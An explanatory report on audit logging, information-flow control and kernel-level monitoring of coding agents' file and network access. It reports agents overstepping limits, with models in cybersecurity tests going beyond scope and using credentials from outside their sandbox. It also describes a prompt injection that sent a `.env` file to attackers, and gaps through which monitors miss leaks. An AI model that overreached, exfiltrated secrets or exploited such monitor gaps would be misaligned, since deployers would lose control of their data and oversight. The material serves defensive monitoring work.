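# Audit logging and runtime monitoring of file and network access by coding agents

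## What a coding agent can read and send, and where it leaves a record

Audit logging means recording what a program did in enough detail that someone can reconstruct it afterwards. Runtime monitoring means examining that activity while the program is running. Administrators have long done both on servers and office computers, and they now have to do both for coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools for reading and editing files, running commands and using the network. People give it programming work, such as finding a bug or getting tests to pass. Claude Code, GitHub Copilot CLI and Gemini CLI are examples.

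The deployer is the person or organisation that runs the agent on its own machines, accounts or data. A deployer has reason to worry about unsanctioned access, which occurs when the agent reads a file or contacts a network address that the task and the deployer's rules do not allow. The larger worry is usually exfiltration, the movement of data to a place where the deployer has not agreed to send it. Detection is early if the signal arrives in time to stop the data from leaving. A later signal can still be useful, but by then the deployer has to change passwords and tell customers.

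### From the model's output to the disk and back

A language model cannot open a file. It takes in text and produces text, and an ordinary program around it does the rest. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, a paper on a monitoring tool of that name, divide an agent into the model, a framework that runs the tools, and a control loop that passes material between them. One turn of the loop goes roughly like this:

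1. The agent program sends the model the task, the conversation so far and a description of the available tools.
2. The model returns text, which may contain a tool call: a structured request for an action, such as reading the file at a given path.
3. The agent program compares the call with its permission settings. It may stop to ask the user, or hand the call to a hook, an outside program that can record the action and sometimes refuse it.
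4. The agent program carries out the call. For this it needs the operating system's kernel, which it reaches through system calls. On Linux, `openat2` opens a file, `execve` starts another program and `connect` opens a network connection.
5. The agent program adds the result to the conversation, whether that is a file's text, a command's output or an error message, and goes back to step 1.

The loop ends when the model returns an answer without a tool call. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, distinguishes tools that retrieve information from tools that change something. Its example is updating a file, where one call reads the file, the model writes the new content, and another call saves it. In this case, the log of tool calls matches what happened on the disk quite closely.

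An agent's tool calls match the files actually opened much less closely once the agent runs commands. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an instruction to find and fix a bug in an authentication module, which can lead the agent to read files, run the compiler and run the tests in Python. A single call to run the tests may open hundreds of files that don't appear in the call itself.

### The user's rights become the agent's

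An agent on a developer's laptop normally has no account of its own. "It runs as you," writes Heaton (2026) in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*. This happens because a new process takes on the user identity of the process that started it, and the kernel uses that identity to decide which files the process may open. The agent also receives the environment variables of the terminal it started in, which often include access keys, and it can use any private network the laptop has joined. If a service starts the agent, the agent gets the service's rights.

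Moving the agent to someone else's servers does not necessarily limit what it can reach. Heaton cites the networking company Tailscale on connecting OpenAI's Codex Cloud, which runs on OpenAI's machines, to a customer's private network: "By default, Codex could reach nearly everything in your tailnet." Tailscale advises customers to give the agent its own identity and rules on the network. This also helps with logging, because the agent's connections then appear under a name that no human shares.

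Deployers accept such broad access because an agent has to read a configuration to repair it. Kim and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which each added freedom makes the agent more useful but also gives an attacker more to exploit. The usual compromise is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks the agent can reach. Even a fairly closed sandbox may contain more information than its builder realises. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put an agent called OpenClaw on its research platform and told it to find out what it could about how and why it was there. The institute had shut off the outside network, apart from internal proxies that led to language models. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name, and pieced together part of the cloud infrastructure and a timeline of the research.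 Because the agent was told to investigate, the result doesn't show how often an agent would do so unprompted.

### Reading a file usually sends it somewhere

Because of step 5 of the loop, the text of a file that the agent reads joins the conversation, and the next request sends the conversation to the company that runs the model. Unless the deployer runs the model on its own hardware, the file's contents leave the machine moments after the agent opens it. They travel over an encrypted connection that the firewall has to allow, because the agent cannot work without it. Many agent programs resend the text on every later turn as part of the conversation history.

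Whether sending a file to the model provider counts as exfiltration depends on what the deployer agreed to. A company that has signed a contract with a provider has presumably accepted that its source code will go there. It may never have considered the production password in the same folder, or the customer records that someone saved as test data. The transfer is technically the same in each case, so the deployer needs a rule about which files the provider may receive before any monitor can detect a breach.

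The time available to stop a file from being sent also depends on which destinations are forbidden. If the file must not reach the model provider, the deployer can act only before the read or in the short gap before the next request. A network log will show a connection to the provider just like the hundreds around it. If the concern is a stranger's server, there is often more time, because the model must first produce at least one more tool call.

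A program can also use a file without the file's contents reaching the provider. When a test program loads a password from a file and connects to a database, the model may receive only the line saying that twelve tests passed. A list of opened files therefore overstates what the provider received. The agent program's record of its requests to the model is better evidence of that.

### Why an agent goes where it should not

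The simplest cause is overreach, in which the agent takes a route nobody allowed while trying to do its job. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the safeguards against cyber misuse were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope, and its actions affected real people and organisations. In an earlier assessment of incidents during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models kept trying to solve the assigned exercise, sometimes tried to stop the task, and never tried to hide the evidence. This is a developer's assessment of its own models, though Anthropic published a transcript for others to examine.

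In prompt injection, someone else places text in a file, web page or tool result, and the model treats it as instructions. Kim and colleagues call the injection indirect when the attacker has no contact with the agent and only leaves the text where the agent may retrieve it. Heaton describes a test by the security firm Adversa AI in which GitHub Copilot CLI, running without confirmation prompts, read a web page with hidden instructions. The contents of a `.env.prod` file, where many projects keep production passwords, reached the testers' server 28 seconds later, and nothing on the screen showed that the file had been sent. One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, and two others refused. GitHub declined to classify the finding as a vulnerability, reasoning that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content.

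An agent might also pursue a goal that its deployer did not set and no attacker planted. This cause is the hardest to find evidence about, because such an agent could have reason to hide its purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive and still unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers, but lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from the company's earlier rating of very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

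All three causes can produce the same system calls, so a kernel log alone will rarely distinguish them. The conversation is more informative, because an overreaching agent tends to state its reasoning openly, and after a prompt injection the planted text should appear in an earlier tool result. For an agent with its own goal, the log's location matters most, because an agent with its user's permissions can edit a log in that user's home directory. A deployer who takes this possibility seriously has to send the records to a machine or account that the agent cannot write to.

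*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how often models tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and the older Mythos 5 in 39%. Few deployers run Mythos itself, but it shares its underlying model with the widely available Fable 5.2, which has stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

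*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation of this type. It gives a model routine tasks in a sandbox with a weakness, and places something that would help finish the task outside the sandbox. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misaligned behaviour far less often than earlier models. That range is higher than Pogorelec's 3%, probably because it counts cases where the model found a way out, while the 3% counts cases where the model used a credential it found there.

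These percentages don't measure how often models behave this way in ordinary work. The scenarios are designed to be tempting, which raises the percentages, but a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, which would lower them. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. The results also depend on the set-up around the model. O’Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures at deployment cut reaching outside by up to 96%. The drop from 39% to about 3% between versions is probably the most useful result for a deployer, because it shows that an estimate made with one model can be badly wrong for its successor.

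### A failing test and a .env file

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a failing test. The error message mentions a missing setting, and the agent opens `.env`, a file in the project folder that holds settings and, in this case, a key issued by a cloud storage company for its service. A little later, the agent uses `curl`, a common program for making web requests, to contact an outside address. The deployer sends all outgoing traffic through a proxy, a server that can log and refuse connections.

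| Moment | Agent's log | Kernel's record | Proxy's log | Issuer's log | Can the deployer still stop the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model returns a call to read `.env` | Tool, path, time | Nothing yet | Nothing new | Nothing | Yes, by refusing the call |
| The agent program opens the file | The file's text, as a result | File opened: path, process, user | Nothing new | Nothing | Yes, by removing the key from the result |
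| The next request goes to the model provider | The conversation, now with the key in it | Encrypted bytes sent by the agent program | Traffic to the provider | Nothing | Too late for the provider, in time for everyone else |
| The model returns the `curl` command | The full command | Nothing yet | Nothing new | Nothing | Yes, by refusing the command |
| `curl` starts and asks for a connection | Command running | Program started; connection to the proxy | Destination name and time | Nothing | Yes, by refusing the connection |
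| The request goes out | The reply, if `curl` prints one | Encrypted bytes sent by `curl` | Volume; content only if the proxy decrypts | Nothing | No, unless the proxy holds the request for inspection |
| Someone uses the key | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Key, time, operation, source address | No, but the issuer can cancel the key |

Only the agent's log contains any hint of why the file was opened, but it is also the easiest record to evade. If the agent runs the tests and the test program loads `.env` itself, the agent's log shows one harmless-looking command, and only the kernel's record shows the file being opened. Zheng and colleagues argue more generally that a single shell command escapes logging inside the application, while a log of system calls lacks the context to distinguish an agent writing a data analysis script from a compromised one writing something malicious. The kernel's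 record would also have missed the agent's access to the key if the key had been in an environment variable when the agent started, because there would have been no file to open.

Because the agent's traffic passes through a proxy, the kernel records a connection to the proxy's address, and the proxy's log records the final destination. The proxy doesn't record which file the process read beforehand. Somebody has to match the kernel's records with the proxy's by time and process before the file read and the connection that followed look suspicious.

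The issuer's log records nothing until someone uses the key, which may be weeks later or never. If the agent sends its request to the storage service to check whether the key still works, the issuer logs the request at once. But the entry shows a valid key used from the deployer's usual network address, so it would not look suspicious.

The agent's log now contains the key as well. If a deployer copies such logs to a central store, secrets will accumulate there, and the deployer needs to remove them or protect the store accordingly.

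### Observing and blocking

Each row of the table that ends in a "yes" requires a component in the path of the action. Observing means copying an event to a log while the action goes ahead, whereas blocking means holding the action until it passes a check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* groups the safeguards on the company's internal use of its models in much the same way, under the headings "asynchronous monitoring" and "blocking interventions". The blocking group includes sandboxes, reviews of code changes and classifiers that can stop an action. A component such as a hook or a proxy can often log a request, refuse it, or do both.

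Only blocking prevents anything by itself, but the check has to be quick because the agent is waiting, and every mistaken refusal interrupts legitimate work. A flat ban on opening `.env` would have prevented the leak in the example, and quite possibly the repair too. Observing can be slower and more thorough. AgentSight, for instance, matches the model's responses with system calls that follow within 100 to 500 milliseconds, then passes the assembled trace to a second language model for judgement while the agent carries on. Whether that judgement counts as early detection depends on how long the agent takes to get from the read to the send.

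In Adversa's test, the whole sequence took 28 seconds. A program can act on an alert in that time, but a person working through a queue of alerts almost certainly cannot. Deployers can partly address this by having a logged event trigger a block. Once the log shows that the agent has opened `.env`, the proxy blocks connections to every address outside a short approved list until the session ends. The agent can then continue its repair, and the deployer has time to find out why it opened the file.

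## What theory says a monitor can detect

In the `.env` example, the proxy blocks every address outside a short list once the agent has opened the file. A stricter version of this rule is a standard example in computer security. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), calls it "No Send after FileRead" and describes a two-state monitor for it. The monitor starts by allowing everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor switches permanently to a second state, which allows everything except sending. If the program then tries to send something, the monitor stops it.

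This monitor needs one bit of memory and no information about the file's contents, so it also stops many harmless messages. The theory, most of it older than language models, explains why no monitor can avoid such mistakes entirely and to what extent better record-keeping can reduce them.

### What a single run can show

Schneider considered every mechanism that watches a program's steps and halts the program when the next step would break a policy. Firewalls, operating system kernels and hooks that can refuse a tool call all work this way. He proved that such a mechanism can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions. It must be possible to judge each run without reference to other runs. A run that has broken the policy must remain in violation whatever happens later. And every violation must show up after a finite number of steps. A policy that meets these conditions is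 called a safety property.

A monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties, because it may not control the actions involved. For example, it cannot stop the clock to enforce a deadline in seconds. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) therefore separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A log that only copies events cannot prevent any action.

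Schneider adds two practical requirements. The program must not be able to alter the monitor, and the monitor's definition of "Send" must cover every way of sending, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". For a coding agent, those ways include pushing to a code repository and looking up a domain name, since the name itself can carry data.

Secrecy fails the first condition. Suppose an agent reads `.env` and then posts "the tests still fail" on a public bug tracker. The message reveals something about the key only if a different key could have changed what the agent posted. A reader learns nothing if the agent would have posted the same words whatever the key was, but learns one bit if it would have posted "the tests pass" for half of all possible keys. The log of the actual run is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether the message leaked information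 about the key.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term "hyperproperty" for a condition on the whole set of runs a system can produce. Its main example is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. A deterministic system with the set of runs T satisfies noninterference if, for every run t in T, there is a run t′ in T with no secret inputs and exactly the same public events. Someone who sees only the public events then cannot tell whether there were any secret inputs. In contrast, "no network write after a file read" can be checked on each run separately, by looking for a file read at one step and a network write at a later one.

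A monitor that sees t cannot check whether t′ exists, but it can enforce a stricter policy that also guarantees secrecy. Schneider observes that all mechanisms claiming to prevent information flow do this. One such policy is to stop every send after a read. A better monitor can refuse fewer harmless runs, but any monitor that watches one run at a time and lets no secret through will have to refuse some.

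### Labels, joins and the branch not taken

Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), offered a finer rule than a ban on sending. Every piece of data has a label, and an ordering determines which labels may flow to which. With two labels, public data may flow to a secret place, but secret data may not flow to a public one. When a program computes something from several inputs, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the lowest label that all the inputs may flow to:

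- public ⊔ public = public
- public ⊔ secret = secret

Before the program writes a result to a place with a fixed label, the system checks that the join of the inputs' labels may flow there. If the place has no fixed label, the system raises its label to match. Denning showed that a consistent set of such rules always forms a lattice, a structure in which any two labels have a join.

A label can list the people allowed to read a document. The join of two such labels is the overlap of their lists. If Ann, Ben and Cleo may read one file, and Ben, Cleo and Dan another, only Ben and Cleo may read a text drawn from both. Labels can also record trust. Anything derived even partly from an untrusted source then counts as untrusted, which is useful against prompt injection.

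Copying a value is an explicit flow, and labels handle it well. Denning distinguished it from implicit flow, in which a secret determines whether something happens. She illustrated the difficulty with a short program by the computer scientist J. S. Fenton, in which `a` is secret and either true or false:

```
b := false;  c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

Suppose the monitor raises a variable's label whenever the program assigns to it inside a branch that depends on a secret. If the secret `a` is true, the program skips the assignment to `c`, so `c` stays false and public. The last line tests `c` and sets `b` to true, and `b` stays public because `c` is public. If `a` is false, `c` becomes true and secret, the program skips the last assignment, and `b` stays false and public. In both cases `b` equals `a` but is labeled public. The monitor misses the leak because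 it updates labels only for assignments that run, and a skipped assignment can also reveal the secret. Denning's remedy was to have the compiler examine both branches beforehand and insert the missing label updates, which requires information that no single run contains.

Her paper also warns that a program with access to a secret could deliberately attempt forbidden operations in a pattern that encodes the secret. The program's owner could then read the secret from the audit log of refused operations. A deployer should therefore protect that log as carefully as the data.

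### A model's context mixes everything

An ordinary program stores values in separate variables, so one secret value need not affect the labels of the others. But a language model writes each response from the whole conversation, any part of which may affect any word. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, therefore give each response the join of the labels of everything the model received. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the eventual result label explosion, in which every item ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. Similarly, a process on ADEPT-50, a system Denning discusses, took on the combined label of all the files it had opened.

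The two labels apply, for example, when a developer asks an agent to repair a test in an open-source project and post updates to the project's public bug tracker.

| Step | Label of the conversation afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the failing test | Public | Allowed |
| It posts the error message on the tracker | Public | Allowed |
| It reads `.env` | Secret | Allowed |
| It tries to upload the corrected test, which contains no settings | Secret | Refused |
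| It tries to search the web for the error message | Secret | Refused |
| It tries to thank a volunteer on the tracker | Secret | Refused |

The corrected test and the thank-you note both count as secret because the model wrote them after reading the file. Nothing the agent does later lowers the label. The tracker's refusals count as early detection under its own rules, but most would annoy the developer, who would probably switch the monitor off.

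One approach is to estimate which parts of the conversation influenced a response. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for the influential messages, generates the response again from those messages alone, and uses only their labels. *GIF* (2026) estimates the information flow between individual tokens, the word fragments a model processes, and passes the estimate to a language model for the final decision. Precision improves, but errors in the estimate can let a secret through. Another approach is to keep the secret out of the conversation.

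### Fides, line by line

Fides is the design that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft. Its central part is a planner, ordinary code that receives each new message and decides whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. The simplest version of the loop, with label tracking but no hiding, goes as follows:

1. A message arrives with label ℓ. The planner appends it to the history and changes the history's label from ℓₕ to ℓₕ ⊔ ℓ.
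2. If the message came from the user or a tool, the loop sends the history and the tool descriptions to the model. The reply gets the join of their labels.
3. If the reply is a tool call, the planner gives the reply's label to the call and to each of its arguments.
4. The loop checks the call against the policy. If the check fails, the tool does not run.
5. If the check succeeds, the tool runs. Its result gets the join of the labels of the call, the arguments and all stored data that the tool may read. Any stored data that the tool may change gets this label as well.
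6. The result becomes the next message, and the loop returns to step 1. If the reply was an answer and not a tool call, the loop gives it to the user and stops.

Costa and colleagues propose two policies for step 4. The first permits an action with consequences only if the call and its arguments are trusted. The second permits sending data only if everyone who can read the destination may also read the data. The first policy alone does nothing to stop overreach, because an agent that has read no untrusted text and decides by itself to upload a key makes a fully trusted call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets a tool send data if the call satisfies either policy, which is reasonable against prompt injection but would allow this upload. A deployer who worries about overreach needs to enforce the second policy.

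In the full version of Fides, when a tool result arrives, a function called HIDE compares its label with the history's. If the result's label is at the same level or lower, the model may see the result, though HIDE checks lists and records item by item in case one entry has a higher label. If the result's label is higher, HIDE stores the value and its label in the planner's memory under a new name, such as `#read_file_0`, and adds only the name to the history, so the history's label doesn't change.

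The model can still use the name in a later tool call. A function called EXPAND then replaces the name with the stored value just before the policy check. The call keeps the history's low label, and only that argument has the higher label.

In the example, reading `.env` now adds `#read_file_0` to a conversation that remains public, so the agent can still upload the corrected test, search the web and thank the volunteer. If it tries to upload `#read_file_0`, the check finds that the argument is secret and blocks the upload. Hiding the key also keeps it from the model provider, which receives the variable's name instead. Without hiding, the provider would receive the key before the first check, because Fides treats queries to the model as harmless by default. Costa and colleagues note that a deployer who disagrees can move the check to cover queries too.

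When the contents of `.env` are hidden, the model cannot read them, even if the test fails because of a setting in that file. Fides has a tool, `inspect`, that reveals a variable and raises the label of the history. Another tool, `query_llm`, sends a question about the variable to an isolated model that has no tools, and can restrict the answer to a fixed format. For example, the isolated model can be asked whether `.env` defines a storage region and limited to answering yes or no. The answer is still secret, but its label also records that it is a single bit, and a policy may allow one bit of secret data.

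*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted Fides for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they could complete very few tasks under strict hiding. The adapted planner may read yes-or-no values. It could recover a whole hidden value by asking often enough, so a cap limits how often it may use the same variable. A cap that protects a random 128-bit key, which takes at least 128 such answers to recover, may not protect a four-digit PIN, which takes only 14.

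Fides guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It prevents direct flows of data, but someone who watches the order of tool calls may still infer a little about the secrets that influenced it. Costa and colleagues accepted this because full noninterference would essentially mean forbidding every publicly visible action after any secret read, as Schneider's two-state monitor would if the files had labels.

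### CaMeL: a plan written before the data arrives

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, protects the plan from untrusted data by writing it before reading that data. A privileged model sees only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program for the whole task, which an interpreter then runs. When a step requires understanding an email or a web page, the program passes the text to a quarantined model that cannot call tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) states the resulting guarantee that untrusted data may influence which of the program's existing branches runs but cannot add a new one.

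This secures the control flow, meaning which tools run and in what order, but not the data flow. If the plan is to find an address in a document and send a report there, an attacker who can edit the document can change the address without changing the plan. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as "Sources" and "Readers", and optional policies can block a call based on these labels. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) points out that CaMeL does no data-flow checks without these policies, so any figure for CaMeL's performance is hard to interpret without knowing whether they were on.

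A system that has the complete plan in advance can warn earlier than Fides can. *CaMeLoT* translates the plan into a form that a model checker can test against the deployer's rules by exploring every possible path. If the plan breaks a rule, CaMeL rejects it before the agent has opened any files. Like the compiler in Denning's approach, the checker examines branches that a given run would skip.

CaMeL's run-time tracking has the gap that Fenton found. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) give the example of an agent that manages a bank account. CaMeL correctly refuses to send an email inside a branch that depends on the balance. But it raises a variable's label only in the branch that runs, so a plan built like Fenton's program can copy a fact about the balance into a public variable, then use that variable to decide whether to send an email. They also found that a loop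 outside the tracked part of CaMeL restarts the plan after a refusal. Each refusal can reveal one bit, as in Denning's warning about records of aborted operations, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret.

A fixed plan probably suits programming less well than office work. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if the right sequence of actions depends on what the tools return. Debugging is almost always data-dependent, because the agent chooses the next file to open after reading the last error message. Fides can handle such tasks by revealing selected values along the way, whereas CaMeL's planner has to anticipate every branch.

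### What the checks cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested Fides in 2025 on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings and planted injections. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o without policy checks, an ordinary planner carried out 152 injections and Fides carried out 21. With the checks on, neither carried out any. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without any attack.

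| Setting | Ordinary planner, no checks | Ordinary planner, checks on | Fides, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Over-tainting explains the middle column. The ordinary planner reads something untrusted early on and can then do little else. Hiding recovers part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where the policy already allowed many tools to run on untrusted data and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised Fides's travel score from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, and current ones would presumably handle variables better. Better models would not help with tasks that the policy is meant to block, such as making a payment because a file contains instructions to do so.

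The result of zero successful injections calls for some caution because the researchers labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels therefore matched the attacks perfectly, whereas a deployer would not know in advance which fields attacks will use. The test also hid data only for being untrusted, never for being secret, and it included no programming tasks. The result is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but weak evidence about how they would handle a coding agent with access to an `.env` file.

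Later measurements confirm a substantial drop in task completion. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL completes half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks when its policy checks are on. They also built an agent in their own small programming language and used the proof checker Lean to prove that the language satisfies a probabilistic form of noninterference. With its checks always on, the agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off, and it resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports a completion rate comparable to CaMeL's without separating the planner from the part that reads data. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a lower completion rate, 33.2%, for Fides's policy when a different system enforced it.

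Kolluri and colleagues put the loss in completed tasks for systems of this type at up to 30%, but argue that the usual comparison is unfair. In practice, an agent without label checks asks a person before each risky action, and benchmarks don't count those approvals. Label checks can identify actions that need no approval. Even basic label tracking reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks. Their own agent, Prudentia, which is built on Fides and is given the policies in advance, completed up to 9% more tasks than Fides without any human help. Their argument is fair for deployers whose staff read each request. Staff who have already turned off the confirmation prompts will instead notice the drop in completed tasks.

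### Lowering a label on purpose

A deployer will eventually want to release something derived from a secret. Declassifying data means deliberately lowering its secrecy label, and endorsing data means deliberately marking it as more trusted. In the example without hidden variables, the developer could check that the corrected test contains no key and declassify that one file. The upload would then go ahead while the rest of the conversation stayed secret.

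Kolluri and colleagues included endorsement in Prudentia but left out declassification. Endorsing an email that lists ten chores replaces ten separate approvals with one. The decision to release a secret depends much more on the recipient and the occasion, so they preferred to ask about each call. *Agent libOS* (2026) limits each release permission to one use, one exact text, one destination and one version of the source data, so an agent that changes the text after approval has to ask again.

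These designs rely on people to review requests, and people who see many requests begin to approve them without reading them. Broad exceptions reduce the number of requests but make the log harder to interpret. Garby and colleagues point out that when Fides's optional exception for yes-or-no values lets one through, an auditor cannot tell whether it was an intended release or a leak. Their language therefore requires an explicit command each time a label is lowered, which a reviewer can find in the code. A deployer could get some of the same benefit by logging the text and destination of each release and the name of the person who approved it.

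### Rules in code and rules in the prompt

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* that telling a model the rules and trusting it to follow them cannot be secure, because anyone who can write into the conversation can influence the judgement that is supposed to stop them. They tested a carefully written prompt that told the model to check identity and consent whenever someone requested private information. When the other party presented the request as joint work on a shared document, the model did not classify this as a request for information, so it never began the check. Their three new attacks extracted between 43.8% and 75.6% of the private items, compared with 1.9% to 3.0% for the attacks that the prompt's designers had discovered.

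Their alternative, FlowSeal, intercepts every call that writes or shares something, regardless of how the model classifies the action. Leakage fell to between 0% and 3.3% across their tests. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best other defence they tested.

The counterargument is that code cannot do the whole job, because somebody has to decide which data is secret, and a rule applied to wrong labels reliably fails. *SPA* (2026) makes the related point that the guarantees of elaborate policies depend on someone having written a correct and complete rule for every tool. FlowSeal uses a language model to judge whether a proposed message reveals a protected record, because no simple rule recognises a paraphrase. Models are also getting harder to fool. Shim and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol had one sixth as many prompt-injection failures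 as a production model from four months earlier.

A rule that exists only in the prompt is still insecure, because an attacker can keep trying even if the failure rate is lower. The lower rate does suggest dividing the work between a model and the software that calls it. In FlowSeal, the interceptor determines when to call the model, and the model receives the records and the proposed message but not the conversation, which might have misled it. *Agent libOS* is stricter, because its classifier can block an action or refer it to a person but can never approve one.

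Enforcement in code also depends on what the code can observe. In step 5 of the Fides loop, the label of a result depends on a list of everything the tool may read. The list is short for a calendar tool, but for a tool that runs shell commands it includes every file the user can open. If the list is complete, even the output of the first test run is labelled secret, and the over-tainting problem returns. If the list leaves out `.env`, a test program can load that file and print the key into a result labelled public. *ActPlane* (2026) raises this objection to both Fides and CaMeL, which check calls at the tool interface and cannot observe what a command does after it starts. ActPlane instead attaches labels to files and processes in the operating system.

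## Recording system calls and what it costs

ActPlane works inside the operating system because every file open passes through the kernel, whether it comes from the agent program, a shell or a test script. Linux can record file opens with `ptrace`, the Linux Audit system, eBPF programs or security-module hooks. Their overhead differs widely, and not all of them can block a file open.

### Inside one file open

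Suppose a test script opens `.env`. Linux goes through roughly these steps:

1. The script puts the file's path in its own memory and makes the system call `openat`.
2. The kernel copies the path, follows any links in it and finds the inode, which is the kernel's own record of the file.
3. The kernel compares the file's permissions with the identity of the user.
4. The kernel calls a hook named `security_file_open`, where each active security module can allow the open or return an error.
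5. The script receives either an error or a file descriptor, a small number that stands for the open file.

A call to `connect` works similarly, with a network address in place of the path and a security hook of its own.

With `ptrace`, which debuggers use, the kernel stops the traced process at the start and end of each system call and wakes a second process, the tracer. The tracer can read and change the call's arguments, so it can stop the process from opening a file. Switching between the processes is slow, and *eBPF for Security Monitoring*, a practitioner's guide, puts the slowdown at two to ten times. A process can have only one tracer, so a monitor cannot attach to a program that a debugger is already tracing.

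Linux Audit records system calls without blocking them. According to *Ellipsis* (2022), the kernel compares each call with an administrator's rules, queues a record if a rule matches, and lets the program continue. A background program called auditd collects the queued records and stores them.

eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into the running kernel. Before loading one, the kernel checks that it will finish and will not touch memory it shouldn't. The program can then run at a tracepoint, a fixed place that the kernel's developers maintain for this purpose, or at a kprobe, which can be almost any function in the kernel but may stop working after an update. At either place it can copy the path and the process number into a buffer for a monitoring program to read. It generally cannot make the open fail, although it can kill the process.

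The hook in step 4 exists to refuse actions. SELinux, a security module, uses such hooks, and since kernel version 5.7 eBPF programs can attach to them too. If the program returns an error, the open fails and the script gets no descriptor. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes a policy language called BPFence. Its compiler rejects a rule that denies an action unless every event in the rule has a security-module hook. If any event comes from a tracepoint or a kprobe, the rule can only raise an alert. A rule with a deadline, such as closing each file within five seconds, can also only raise an alert, because there is no action to refuse when the time runs out.

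The hook's late position also makes its records more trustworthy. A monitor that reads the path in step 1 reads it from the script's own memory. If the script changes the path before the kernel copies it, the log will show the wrong file. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) finds that 282 of Linux's 407 system calls take at least one argument that can be changed this way, and in 96 of those calls such an argument identifies a file. An agent repairing a test is unlikely to change a path this way by accident, but the hook is the better choice for a deployer who worries about hostile code. However, an open that fails in step 3 never reaches `security_file_open`. Failed calls are therefore worth recording separately, since a failed attempt to read a forbidden file can be the earliest warning.

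macOS and Windows have their own interfaces. Apple's Endpoint Security framework reports file opens and program starts to approved security software, and can hold an open until that software answers. Network connections go through a separate Apple interface. On Windows, Microsoft's free tool Sysmon logs program starts and connections but not ordinary file reads. Windows can separately log reads of files that an administrator selects, and security products install file-system filters that can refuse an open. *eBPF Runtime Observability for Codex CLI*, a practitioner's article, advises most macOS users to rely on the agent's sandbox, because open tools for this kind of monitoring are mostly written for Linux.

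### Picking out the agent's events

A kernel log covers the whole machine, and most of it has nothing to do with the agent. Recorders usually identify the agent's events by following process creation. AgentSight starts a list with the agent's own process and adds all its descendants. A filter in the kernel then discards events from all other processes before they reach the log. *logira* (2026), the documentation of an open recorder of that name, describes a simpler method, in which the recorder runs the agent in a control group, a kernel grouping that new processes inherit from their parents.

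Filtering by program name is less reliable. *eBPF Runtime Observability for Codex CLI* gives a sample policy for Tetragon, an open monitoring tool, that selects events from the program file of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If Codex starts a shell that runs `curl`, the policy misses the connection because it comes from a different program file. Tetragon can include child processes, but the sample does not use that option.

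The overhead also depends on where events are filtered. Houssel and colleagues ran two identical containers and traced only one of them. Starting programs used 0.45% more processor time when the kernel triggered the probe only for the chosen control group, and 0.85% more when the probe ran for every event and then checked the group. Sending every event to an ordinary program and filtering there raised the overhead to 1.66% and doubled the volume of records.

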